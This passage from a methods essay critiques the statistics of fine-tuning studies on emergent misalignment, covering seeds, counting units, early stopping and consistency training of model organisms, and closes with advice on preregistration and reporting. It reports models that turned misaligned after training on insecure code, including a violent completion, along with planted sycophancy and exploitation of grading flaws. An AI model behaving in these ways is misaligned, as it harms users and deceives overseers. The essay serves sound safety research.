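Some of the tests must also have used far fewer than 720 answers per model. Scores between 0 and 10 can't have a standard deviation much above 5, so with 720 answers from each model the standard error of the difference can't exceed about 0.26. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, an effect of 1.34 with a p-value of 0.205 implies a standard error of about 1.06, so at least one of the two checkpoints must have contributed fewer than about 50 answers. The researchers probably excluded answers consisting of code, which a model fine-tuned on code may produce often. Because the training affects which answers are excluded, excluding them could bias the comparison,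 just as dropping failed runs can.

Two seeds can agree within sampling error even when an effect is "significant with one seed only". The two effects for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base are 0.95 apart, but the standard error of that gap is about 1.4, so sampling error could easily explain it. The clearest disagreement is in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the researchers classed as unaffected. Its two effects are 0.70 apart with a standard error of 0.25 (p ≈ 0.005, if the answers are independent). A team that ran only the second seed could have reported that insecure code made this model better behaved.

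Two seeds are barely enough to test the recipe. A t-test on the two effects gives a p-value of 0.054 for Qwen3-235B and 0.11 for DeepSeek-V3.1, although DeepSeek's effect is more than three times as large. The 95 percent interval for DeepSeek's effect runs from −4.9 to 12.4, which is wider than the scoring scale. Even with two significant results out of two, up to 78 percent of runs could show no significant effect.

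Pooling the variation across all 11 models with two seeds gives more information, assuming that runs vary equally in each model. The standard deviation between runs is then about 0.53 points, and the p-value is 0.013 for Qwen3-235B, 0.002 for Llama-3.1-70B, and below 0.0001 for DeepSeek-V3.1. By this analysis, the evidence is stronger for a model with one significant seed than for a model in which both were significant. But the assumption is doubtful, since the two seeds' effects differed by 0.04 in one model and 1.36 in another. Running a few models five or more times each would have been more informative than running many models twice.

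The same question of what to count as an observation arises when the researchers compare models. They report that models with better initial alignment lost more of it when trained on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60, p = 0.002). A correlation of that size needs about 24 observations to give that p-value, which suggests they counted most models twice, once for each seed. With one observation for each of the 13 models, including GPT-4o, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.03.

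Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, document a full reversal between seeds in a different field, mathematical reasoning. They trained Qwen3-8B on its own solutions, keeping either those that matched the known answer or those that agreed with the majority of the model's attempts. For each method, they divided the number of problems the model could no longer solve by the number it had newly learned to solve, so a lower ratio is better.

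| Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Majority vote | 0.55 | 1.53 | 1.33 |

Majority voting looked better with the first seed and worse with the next two. Pooling the problems from the two later seeds gives a p-value of 0.0076, but Xu and colleagues don't rely on it because there are too few seeds to support it. A t-test on the three differences between the methods, one per seed, gives a p-value of about 0.26.

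### Why a stopping point can look safe

Schreiber and Goldstein also claim that developers can usually avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early. For each of the seven runs that ended with a significant effect, they found the latest checkpoint at which the models trained on secure and insecure code did not differ significantly. At these "safe" checkpoints, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task.

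The weakness of this criterion is that it counts any non-significant difference as safe, however imprecise the measurement. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the latest safe checkpoint was step 36 of 40. The standard error at the end of that run was about 0.9 points. If it was similar at step 36, a difference of 1.7 points would still have counted as safe, which is more than the final effect in Qwen3-235B. Noisier measurements lead to later stopping points, which makes early stopping seem to sacrifice less task performance.

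The search also gives each run several chances to look safe. Suppose a real difference is present at five successive checkpoints and each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the tests were independent, at least one would miss it 67 percent of the time. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the true figure is lower, but still higher than the 20 percent for a single test.

A stopping point that is safe in one run may not be safe in the next. In Qwen3-235B, the latest safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a developer who stopped the second run at step 24 would have released a misaligned model. Xu and colleagues saw similar variation in timing when they trained a model by reinforcement learning. It collapsed into endless repetition with all three seeds, after one, two and three updates.

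Further tests by Schreiber and Goldstein show that a "safe" checkpoint can still differ from a model trained on secure code when system prompts encourage bad behaviour. With such prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 percent of the time, close to the fully trained version (52 to 53 percent) and well above the version trained on secure code (21 to 27 percent).

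The case for early stopping is strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1. With both seeds, the latest safe checkpoint was step 8, when the model had learned at least 93 percent of the task. With the first seed, the gap stayed near zero until step 8, then grew to 3 points. An equivalence test, followed by new runs and new prompts at the chosen step, would be more reliable.

### Sensitivity to the training data

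More seeds do not help when every run uses the same flawed dataset. Rao and colleagues discovered one such flaw, the length mismatch described in the first section. They conclude from it and a second finding that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed.

An earlier study had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden change of direction in the model's weights during training. Rao and colleagues' second finding was that this change appeared in the first phase of training but not in the later ones, so it is not a dependable sign of misalignment.

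Nadaf objects that the length mismatch was in the safe answers that Rao and colleagues generated themselves, not in the datasets of the studies they criticise. The objection fairly limits their conclusion, because the mismatch undermines claims about recovery but not the evidence that misalignment occurs.

The finding about length also comes mainly from one base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and one dataset of financial advice, although the researchers mention similar trends with medical advice. They measured misalignment with 50 answers to each of the eight selected questions. A team would need several independently written sets of safe answers, some long and some short, to learn whether length is the property that matters.

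### Counting prompts or answers

Nadaf used the same base model to study the cause of emergent misalignment, and found a small set of directions along which its activations differ between reckless and cautious speakers. These directions exist before any harmful fine-tuning. When Nadaf removed them from the activations throughout training on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 percent.

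The 27.7 percent comes from 2,100 answers to 83 prompts, across three seeds. If the answers were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 26 to 30 percent. But answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so Nadaf treats each prompt as one observation and reports an interval from 21 to 35 percent, more than three times as wide. The effect is large enough that the conclusion is the same with either interval.

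It does matter for smaller effects. In another experiment, Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the model's weights along a related set of directions. Nadaf measured how strongly the model preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one, using 195 pairs of answers to 75 prompts.

| Unit of analysis | Number | Effect on the preference | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of answers | 195 | −0.541 | 0.033 |
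| Prompt | 75 | −0.647 | 0.052 |

The estimated effect is larger when each prompt counts once, but the result is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. Two-sided tests would give p-values about twice as high, so neither result would be significant at that level.

An equivalence result changed in the same way. Nadaf tested whether an edit to the weights had equal effects on broad misalignment and on the ability to portray a bad character. With 195 pairs, the interval for the difference ran from −0.33 to 0.14 standard deviations, inside the margin of 0.4 set in advance. With 75 prompts, standard errors can be up to 1.6 times as large (the square root of 195/75), and the interval no longer fitted inside the margin. Nadaf therefore reports only that the test found no difference.

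Some disagreements depend on the measure, and more runs would not resolve them. Nadaf compared a model trained on bad data from four subjects with a merger of four models, each trained on one subject. Joint training had an effect 12.6 units larger than merging on the log-probability of misaligned answers, the measure chosen in advance, but 9.2 units smaller on the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. Both intervals exclude zero, and the standard deviation between seeds was only about 0.2 units.

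The random directions were a single draw, so even the intervals based on prompts leave out any variation between draws.

### Changes between phases

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested how planted behaviours change under consistency training, which teaches a model to respond similarly across repeated attempts or different wordings. They made 108 model organisms from seven base models. Each organism had one of four behaviours, including emergent misalignment and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem). They then applied seven forms of consistency training and compared the behaviour before and after in 602 runs.

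Emergent misalignment decreased in 115 of 160 runs, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Sycophancy decreased in only 43 of 174, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. These tests treat every run as an independent coin toss, but the runs for each behaviour started from only 27 organisms, with about six runs per organism. If all the runs from one organism changed in the same direction, the sample size would be 27. The p-value would then be between 0.02 and 0.05 for emergent misalignment and about 0.01 for sycophancy. For a third behaviour, exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, it would rise from 0.0005 to about 0.25. These larger p-values assume the worst case, so the true values lie between them and the original ones.

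Counting only the direction of change also hides how much its size varies. Across the five smaller base models, the five methods that train on the model's own answers raised sycophancy by an average of 4.1 percentage points. The increase was 19.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B, so the other four averaged about 0.2. The evidence that these methods amplify sycophancy by a meaningful amount therefore comes mostly from one base model.

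The decrease in emergent misalignment may have little to do with consistency. Africa and Mani ran a control in which they simply trained models on their own most likely answers, and misalignment decreased in 80 percent of the 20 runs. They suggest that training on self-generated answers is the main cause. They also excluded runs in which the first phase failed to install the behaviour, so their results apply only to models in which that phase succeeded.

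Exploitation of the grading increased in all ten runs of the 70-billion-parameter models, although it had usually decreased in smaller models. Those ten runs come from just two organisms, trained from two closely related base models with one seed each. Africa and Mani rightly call this result exploratory.

The table sets each main claim beside the scope that its evidence supports.

| Study | Claim as reported | Supported scope | Missing replicate |
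|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Emergent misalignment is far from universal, and early stopping usually avoids it | Pairs of checkpoints trained on one code dataset, with two runs for most models | More runs per model, and new prompts at the stopping point |
| Rao and colleagues | The evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than claimed | Apparent recovery depended on answer length in one base model | Independently written safe datasets and other base models |
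| Nadaf | Directions that exist before fine-tuning carry broad misalignment | Prompts of a similar kind, in one base model | Other base models and more draws of the random directions |
| Africa and Mani | Consistency training suppresses emergent misalignment and amplifies sycophancy | Organisms that passed phase 1, with large differences between base models | More base models, and more organisms at 70 billion parameters |
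| Xu and colleagues | The outcome of majority-vote training varies between seeds | One base model, on mathematics | More seeds and other base models |

### Existence claims and frequency claims

Weak statistics within a study matter less for an existence claim, such as "narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misbehaviour", because one sound case is enough to establish it. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a strong candidate for such a case. When asked to finish a sentence about being betrayed by someone it had trusted, the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun, while the version trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship.

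A finding of emergent misalignment is sound only if the control is fair, the judge is accurate and the result is not just a chance finding among many tests. Schreiber and Goldstein's results clearly meet the last condition. They tested 23 combinations of model and seed, and seven showed significant misalignment, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance alone. Five or six remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

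Agreement across models can also make up for having few runs of each. When the same researchers trained their 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly more misaligned. Even if we ignore the p-values and count each model once, 12 increases out of 12 would happen by chance only once in 4,096 times. The models come from four families, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. This advice also overlaps with test questions about safety and harm, and only seven of the 12 models became less truthful.

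Replications by different laboratories add the most evidence when they use different methods. Rao and colleagues, Nadaf, and Africa and Mani all use the original eight questions, alone or with other questions, and all count an answer as misaligned if a judge scores it below 30 out of 100. An error in those questions or that cutoff could affect all three. The GPT-4o replication is more independent because it found the effect with new prompts and on separate tests of deception and truthfulness.

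"Emergent misalignment is rare" is a claim about frequency and needs much more evidence. Two of 12 models is 17 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from 2 to 48 percent, even if the 12 were a random sample of models. The count also depends on the test, because a less precise one would have found fewer significant effects. Most of all, it depends on the fine-tuning recipe, since the same 12 models produced two consistent cases with insecure code and 12 cases with medical advice.

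A developer deciding whether to check a fine-tuned model for emergent misalignment needs to know only that it can occur, but skipping the check because the model is small requires knowing how often small models become misaligned after training on similar data. The insecure code results alone cannot establish this, because even the smallest models became misaligned when the training data changed.

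## Writing the plan and the report

Most of the recalculations in the previous section were possible only because the researchers published separate results for each seed, prompt or model. A team can make its own study as easy to check by writing a plan before the first phase, recording any changes, and reporting each result with the choices behind it.

### The plan before phase 1

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. In a study with several phases, the team should also write down how the phases connect. Suppose the team in the agreement study starts again and wants to make a claim about one recipe with a family-wise error rate of 5 percent. It tests phase 2 at the 5 percent level and, if phase 2 passes, applies Holm's procedure to phases 3 and 4. Each run counts as one observation.

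| Phase | What it inherits | Reserved data | Gate or test | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a recipe | Base model and judge | Seeds 1–12 and 200 prompts | Run six recipes once and the best two three more times, then keep the one with the higher average in the new runs | No claim depends on this phase |
| 2. Install the behaviour | The chosen recipe | Seeds 13–20 (four organisms, four controls) and 500 new prompts | Average difference of at least 5 points, and a significant result | Stop, and list phases 3 and 4 as "not tested" |
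| 3. Test for spread | All eight checkpoints from phase 2 | 300 new prompts on other subjects | Organisms agree more often than controls | Report the failure and continue to phase 4 |
| 4. Test the detection tool | The same eight checkpoints | 300 further prompts, with the tool's settings fixed before phase 2 | The tool scores organisms higher than controls | Report the failure |

All four organisms continue to phases 3 and 4, even if one shows little agreement, because dropping it would limit the later claims to runs that passed.

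Reserving seeds matters as much as reserving prompts. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of models that predict how a small drone moves, began with ten exploratory seeds. The researchers excluded these from the final analysis, for which they had reserved seeds 100 to 119.

A reader still has to trust that nobody tried the reserved seeds early. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) removes the need for this trust by calculating every seed from a hash of the protocol (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file) combined with random numbers published after the registration. Nobody could therefore have run the final experiment before registering it. The method needs only a few lines of code, but it does not reveal how many recipes a team tried with other seeds beforehand.

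For the rest of the plan, a team needs a list of choices that could affect the result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 of them in seven groups: the model, its tools and environment, the prompts, the experimental design, the processing of responses, the analysis and the reporting. To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number just seen. Combining nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed a stronger bias than people typically have, some showed none, and some showed the reverse.

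The list covers experiments on existing models, so a fine-tuning team has to add its training choices: the data, the objective, the hyperparameters, the number of runs, and the rules for stopping a run and choosing a checkpoint. Vaccaro also asks researchers to disclose their pilot work, such as how many prompts they tried. For fine-tuning, the equivalent is how many recipes the team tried, including those it abandoned after one bad run.

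Planning at this level takes time, and a team may later have to report an analysis it no longer thinks is best. Some economists have argued that registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because researchers can easily repeat them until one works. In fine-tuning studies, this applies most to evaluation, because trying fifty judge prompts is much cheaper than training a model fifty times.

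### Planning a later phase after reading an earlier one

A team often can't plan phase 4 in detail until it knows the results of phase 1. Vaccaro's template allows for this with rules that the team writes in advance, such as switching to harder questions if a pilot model answers more than 90 percent correctly. When the team can't foresee the possible outcomes, it can instead freeze the plan for a later phase after reading the earlier results.

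This is legitimate if the later data are new. Suppose phase 3 has a false-positive rate of at most 5 percent whatever result *r* the earlier phases gave. Then, if there is no real effect,

P(false positive) = Σ P(*r*) × P(false positive | *r*) ≤ 0.05,

because an average of numbers that are all at most 0.05 is also at most 0.05. The earlier results can influence the hypothesis, the sample size and the test, but their data cannot count again as evidence. For a claim about a recipe, the later data must include fresh runs as well as fresh prompts.

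Two recent studies followed up their own results in this way. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) examines whether a model's summaries preserve how certain a claim was. It found no effect with ten test claims, then found one after fifty more were written. Because the new claims might have been written to suit the hypothesis, the study followed with another sixty, published them with a prediction and a decision rule, and then ran the test once. The effect appeared again, at about the predicted size.

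*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) had the opposite outcome. It compared prompts for AI agents that search for the best option using noisy measurements, and only one difference, about 0.07, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. When the researchers repeated that comparison with 120 unused seeds, the difference fell to 0.008 (95 percent interval −0.036 to 0.052). The better prompt scored the same as before, while the weaker one improved, so the original difference probably came from bad luck in the weaker prompt's original runs.

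A team has fewer new choices to make if its later plan keeps most of the earlier one. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* changed the model for its second study but kept the hypotheses and the rules for reaching a verdict.

### Registrations with several phases

*A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) studied whether a model admits that it is missing data. The model read a log in which a database query had never returned, then answered a question that depended on the missing result. In phase 1, Rocchia asked the model to add a structured record with a section for unresolved items. The record mentioned the missing data in 29 of 100 cases, compared with 5 of 100 for a simpler record.

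Rocchia designed phase 2 after reading this result and published the frozen plan before collecting the new answers. The phase compared how the record and a simple request to be honest each affected the main answer. A judge model scored the answers, and Rocchia fixed a rule for checking it against human labels. The labels could remove a claim but never create one, and Rocchia would make no claim if the human and the judge agreed on less than 80 percent of any category.

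The comparison depended on only four answers, all favouring the honesty request (p = 0.125). The human agreed with the judge on 11 of 15 answers (73 percent) in the decisive category, so the check failed. Rocchia therefore claims neither an effect nor the absence of one. Without the rule, it would have been tempting to report a null result or describe the four answers as a trend. The drawback was that the study reached no confirmatory conclusion from 800 model responses. Registering an equivalence test would have made a negative conclusion possible in principle, though not with a judge that failed its check.

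The two phases also used the same 100 logs. In phase 2, mentions of the missing data were again more common in the record (30 cases against 6). This shows that the result is stable when the model answers again, but not that it would hold for other logs.

*TypedCSIP* (2026), about a method for classifying conflicts between Chinese laws, has a stricter plan. It fixes 18 seeds for each condition and forbids adding more. The researchers test a second base model only if the first passes, and they committed to giving up the method as a main contribution if it fails. Fixing the number of seeds prevents a team from adding runs until a marginal result becomes significant, but it also prevents them from collecting more data when a real effect narrowly misses the threshold. If training fails, the software replaces the run with a backup seed. The results then describe only runs that finished, so the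 report should include the number of replacements.

Software can enforce a plan too. In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), which studies language models that decide how long to compute, an early gate required an improvement of 0.02. No candidate reached it, so the researchers stopped that line of work. They wrote a separate plan for a new study with one final test, and their program prevented them from running that test twice.

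### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes running the confirmatory test on the first suitable model released after registration, because researchers can't adjust their methods to a model that doesn't exist yet.

The researchers tested the idea on two tasks in which the true effect was zero. Models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated in the first task, and which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories in the second. The researchers tried 11 prompts and settings on up to 20 models, and counted a "hack" whenever the false effect passed a threshold, such as 53 percent when the true figure was 50. On the next model released, the hack failed in 17 of 23 cases for the first task (74 percent) and 32 of 44 for the second (73 percent). In their own registered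 test, it failed in 6 of 7.

These figures partly reflect chance. In the food task, 44 of 184 valid combinations of model and setting (24 percent) passed the threshold. A setting that passed on one model passed on the next 27 percent of the time, which is barely higher. Many of these hacks were therefore probably lucky results, and testing new diaries on the same model might also have exposed them. In the review task, 12 percent of combinations passed, but a setting that passed on one model passed on the next 26 percent of the time, so some settings probably had a real effect.

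A fine-tuning team could freeze its recipe and apply it to the next suitable base model. This would test whether the recipe works beyond the model it was developed on, but it adds only one base model to the evidence. The median wait for a new model was about ten days, although that figure comes from chat models by four large developers, and the team needs a model it can fine-tune. A failure would also be hard to interpret, since the new model may need a different learning rate. This approach therefore suits a claim about several base models better than a claim about one recipe.

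### Recording changes

Almost every plan changes, and it matters which results the team had already seen when it made each change. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) includes a table of every plan and amendment, with a column for the results that the researchers had not yet seen. The table shows that they made one correction before any main run and another after a first attempt had revealed faults.

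*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) gives an example of a sound correction. The planned test counted pairs in which both predictions were right, on the assumption that guessing would achieve this 25 percent of the time. Simulations showed that some kinds of guessing could reach 50 percent, so Sion changed the test before collecting the data.

If the team changes the plan after collecting the data, it should report how the change affects the results. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) omits a planned step from its confidence interval calculation. It lists the omission among its deviations and reports that including the step leaves all ten main results above zero, with intervals of nearly the same width.

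The record should also include planned work that was not done. *When the harness decides success* (2026) lists the registered parts of the study that the researchers dropped, including an entire second phase. Dates need outside confirmation. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) acknowledges that the dates in its log are self-reported, and specifies which of its 13 related tests had rules fixed beforehand. A public registry would settle the dates. Rocchia used GitHub's activity log instead, and notes that the log could not rule out a hidden parallel version of the project.

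### Separating registered tests from exploratory ones

Each result in the report needs a label, and *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) uses three. A confirmatory result comes from a rule the researchers fixed in advance and applied once to unseen data. An exploratory result comes from data they used to decide what to try next. A post hoc result comes from an analysis they chose after seeing the outcome, even if the data were confirmatory.

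Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues show how this works in a large fine-tuning study, *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026). The "recipe" is the procedure used to build a benchmark. The benchmark in this study tests whether a search model can find a language model's rewording of a maths problem. The researchers trained one search model on examples written with the benchmark's prompt and another on examples verified by algebra software. Over eight seeds, the first scored 45 points higher than the second on the easiest part of the benchmark, but only 10 points higher at finding real problems printed in two languages.

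Their confirmatory group contains the predictions they wrote down before seeing the data, each with a threshold and a result that would refute it. They predicted that scores would fall step by step as the training prompt became less like the benchmark's, which happened on the hardest part of the benchmark but not on the easiest. They also predicted that a similar method would raise scores on another benchmark, but the scores fell. They report both failures in the main text. The exploratory group includes 66 comparisons of models and 15 intervals from a further benchmark, and they warn that the p-values in this group are descriptive and don't establish significance.

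The separation makes the paper easier to judge. However, the paper does not correct for multiple tests in either group, so each success is weaker evidence than it would be if it were the only test. The predictions were stored in the scripts that ran the experiments, which preserves their wording, but an outside timestamp would be better evidence of when they were written.

Habibullah and colleagues also explain what each margin of error includes, which matters because margins that look alike in a table can measure different things. One model was trained on the same 6,145 examples with every seed, so its margin reflects only variation from training, while the other was trained on a new sample each time, so its margin also reflects the choice of data.

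### The conditioning statement

A conditioning statement is a sentence that names the upstream choices a result depends on and makes clear which of them the team varied. It belongs beside the main result, including in the abstract, because many readers go no further. The agreement study could use these three:

- **One checkpoint:** "This checkpoint agreed with mistaken medical claims 8 points more often than its control (95 percent interval 3 to 13, over prompts). We chose it as the best of six and trained the control once."
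- **One recipe:** "Over four new runs, our recipe raised agreement by 1 point on average (−15 to 17, over runs). We varied the seed but kept the data, base model and judge the same, and compared all four runs with a single control."
- **A family of recipes:** "Across five recipes with four pairs of runs each, this kind of training raised agreement on other subjects by 10 points on average (3 to 17, for similar recipes). The effect of a single new recipe could lie between −6 and 26 points. All runs used one base model and one judge."

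Each statement begins with what the team replicated, so that readers see the scope before the number.

### The results table

A single table can show the same information for every phase. Readers can use the first three columns to judge how far to trust the estimate, and the last two show its 95 percent interval at each scope. Suppose the detection tool identified the behaviour 9 points more often in the checkpoint than in the control in phase 4.

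| Result | Inherited choices | Upstream runs | Selection data reused? | Estimate | Interval for these checkpoints or recipes | Interval for the wider scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2, original checkpoint | Best of six checkpoints | 1 organism, 1 control | Run yes, prompts no | 8 points | 3 to 13 | See next row |
| Phase 2, fresh runs | Recipe that produced the best checkpoint | 4 organisms, 1 control | No, except the old control | 1 point | Not needed | Recipe: −15 to 17 |
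| Phase 3, original checkpoint | Best of six checkpoints | 1 organism, 1 control | Run yes, prompts no | 10 points | 4 to 16 | Recipe: −3 to 23, before any selection bias |
| Phase 3, five recipes | One base model and judge | 20 organisms, 20 controls | No | 10 points | 7 to 13 | Family: 3 to 17 |
| Phase 4, original checkpoint | Best of six checkpoints | 1 organism, 1 control | Run yes, prompts no | 9 points | 1 to 17 | Not estimated |

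The table's interval for the fresh runs is wide mainly because the control has only one run. If runs of the control vary as much as runs of the recipe, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the standard error is 4.4 × √(1/4 + 1) = 4.9 points. With only four runs to estimate the variation, the interval extends 3.18 standard errors, or about 16 points, on each side. Training three more controls would reduce that to about 8 points.

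A study with many checkpoints also needs a list of them. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* gives each checkpoint a fixed name, lists its seed, training set and completed tests, and marks the remaining tests "not yet".

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can often spot a problem from the paper alone.

- **How many training runs support the claim?** A very small p-value beside a sample size in the thousands, with no mention of seeds, usually means that the researchers counted prompts.
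- **How many recipes did the team try?** Be wary if the paper describes just one, with unusually specific settings and no explanation of where they came from.
- **Did the data that chose the recipe also test it?** Look for the same prompt set, or exactly the same score, in the selection and the final result.
- **When did the team set the gate?** A threshold just below the observed score, with no date or justification, is a warning sign.
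- **What happened to the runs that failed?** The number of checkpoints may drop between one table and the next without comment.
- **Did any prediction fail?** A long study in which every registered prediction succeeded, and nothing in the plan changed, deserves a closer look at the timestamps.
- **Does the abstract claim more than the team replicated?** Compare the subject of its main sentence with whatever the study has several of.

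### Reporting a single run

A small team that has the budget for only one run of a recipe can still make an honest contribution by fixing the seed in advance and reporting that run whatever the result. The estimate then has no selection bias, although the team can't tell how much another run would differ.

The team can test the checkpoint on fresh prompts, have people check a sample of the judge's scores, and make a claim about that checkpoint or, if the behaviour is surprising, claim only that it can occur. It should report that one successful run is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent, according to the formula behind Choi and colleagues' recipe cards. It can also report how much run-to-run variation the result could withstand, as calculated earlier for phase 3.

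Publishing the weights, data and training code lets other groups add runs. If five groups each train the recipe once with a different seed and report the result regardless of the outcome, together they have a replication that none of them had the resources to run alone.
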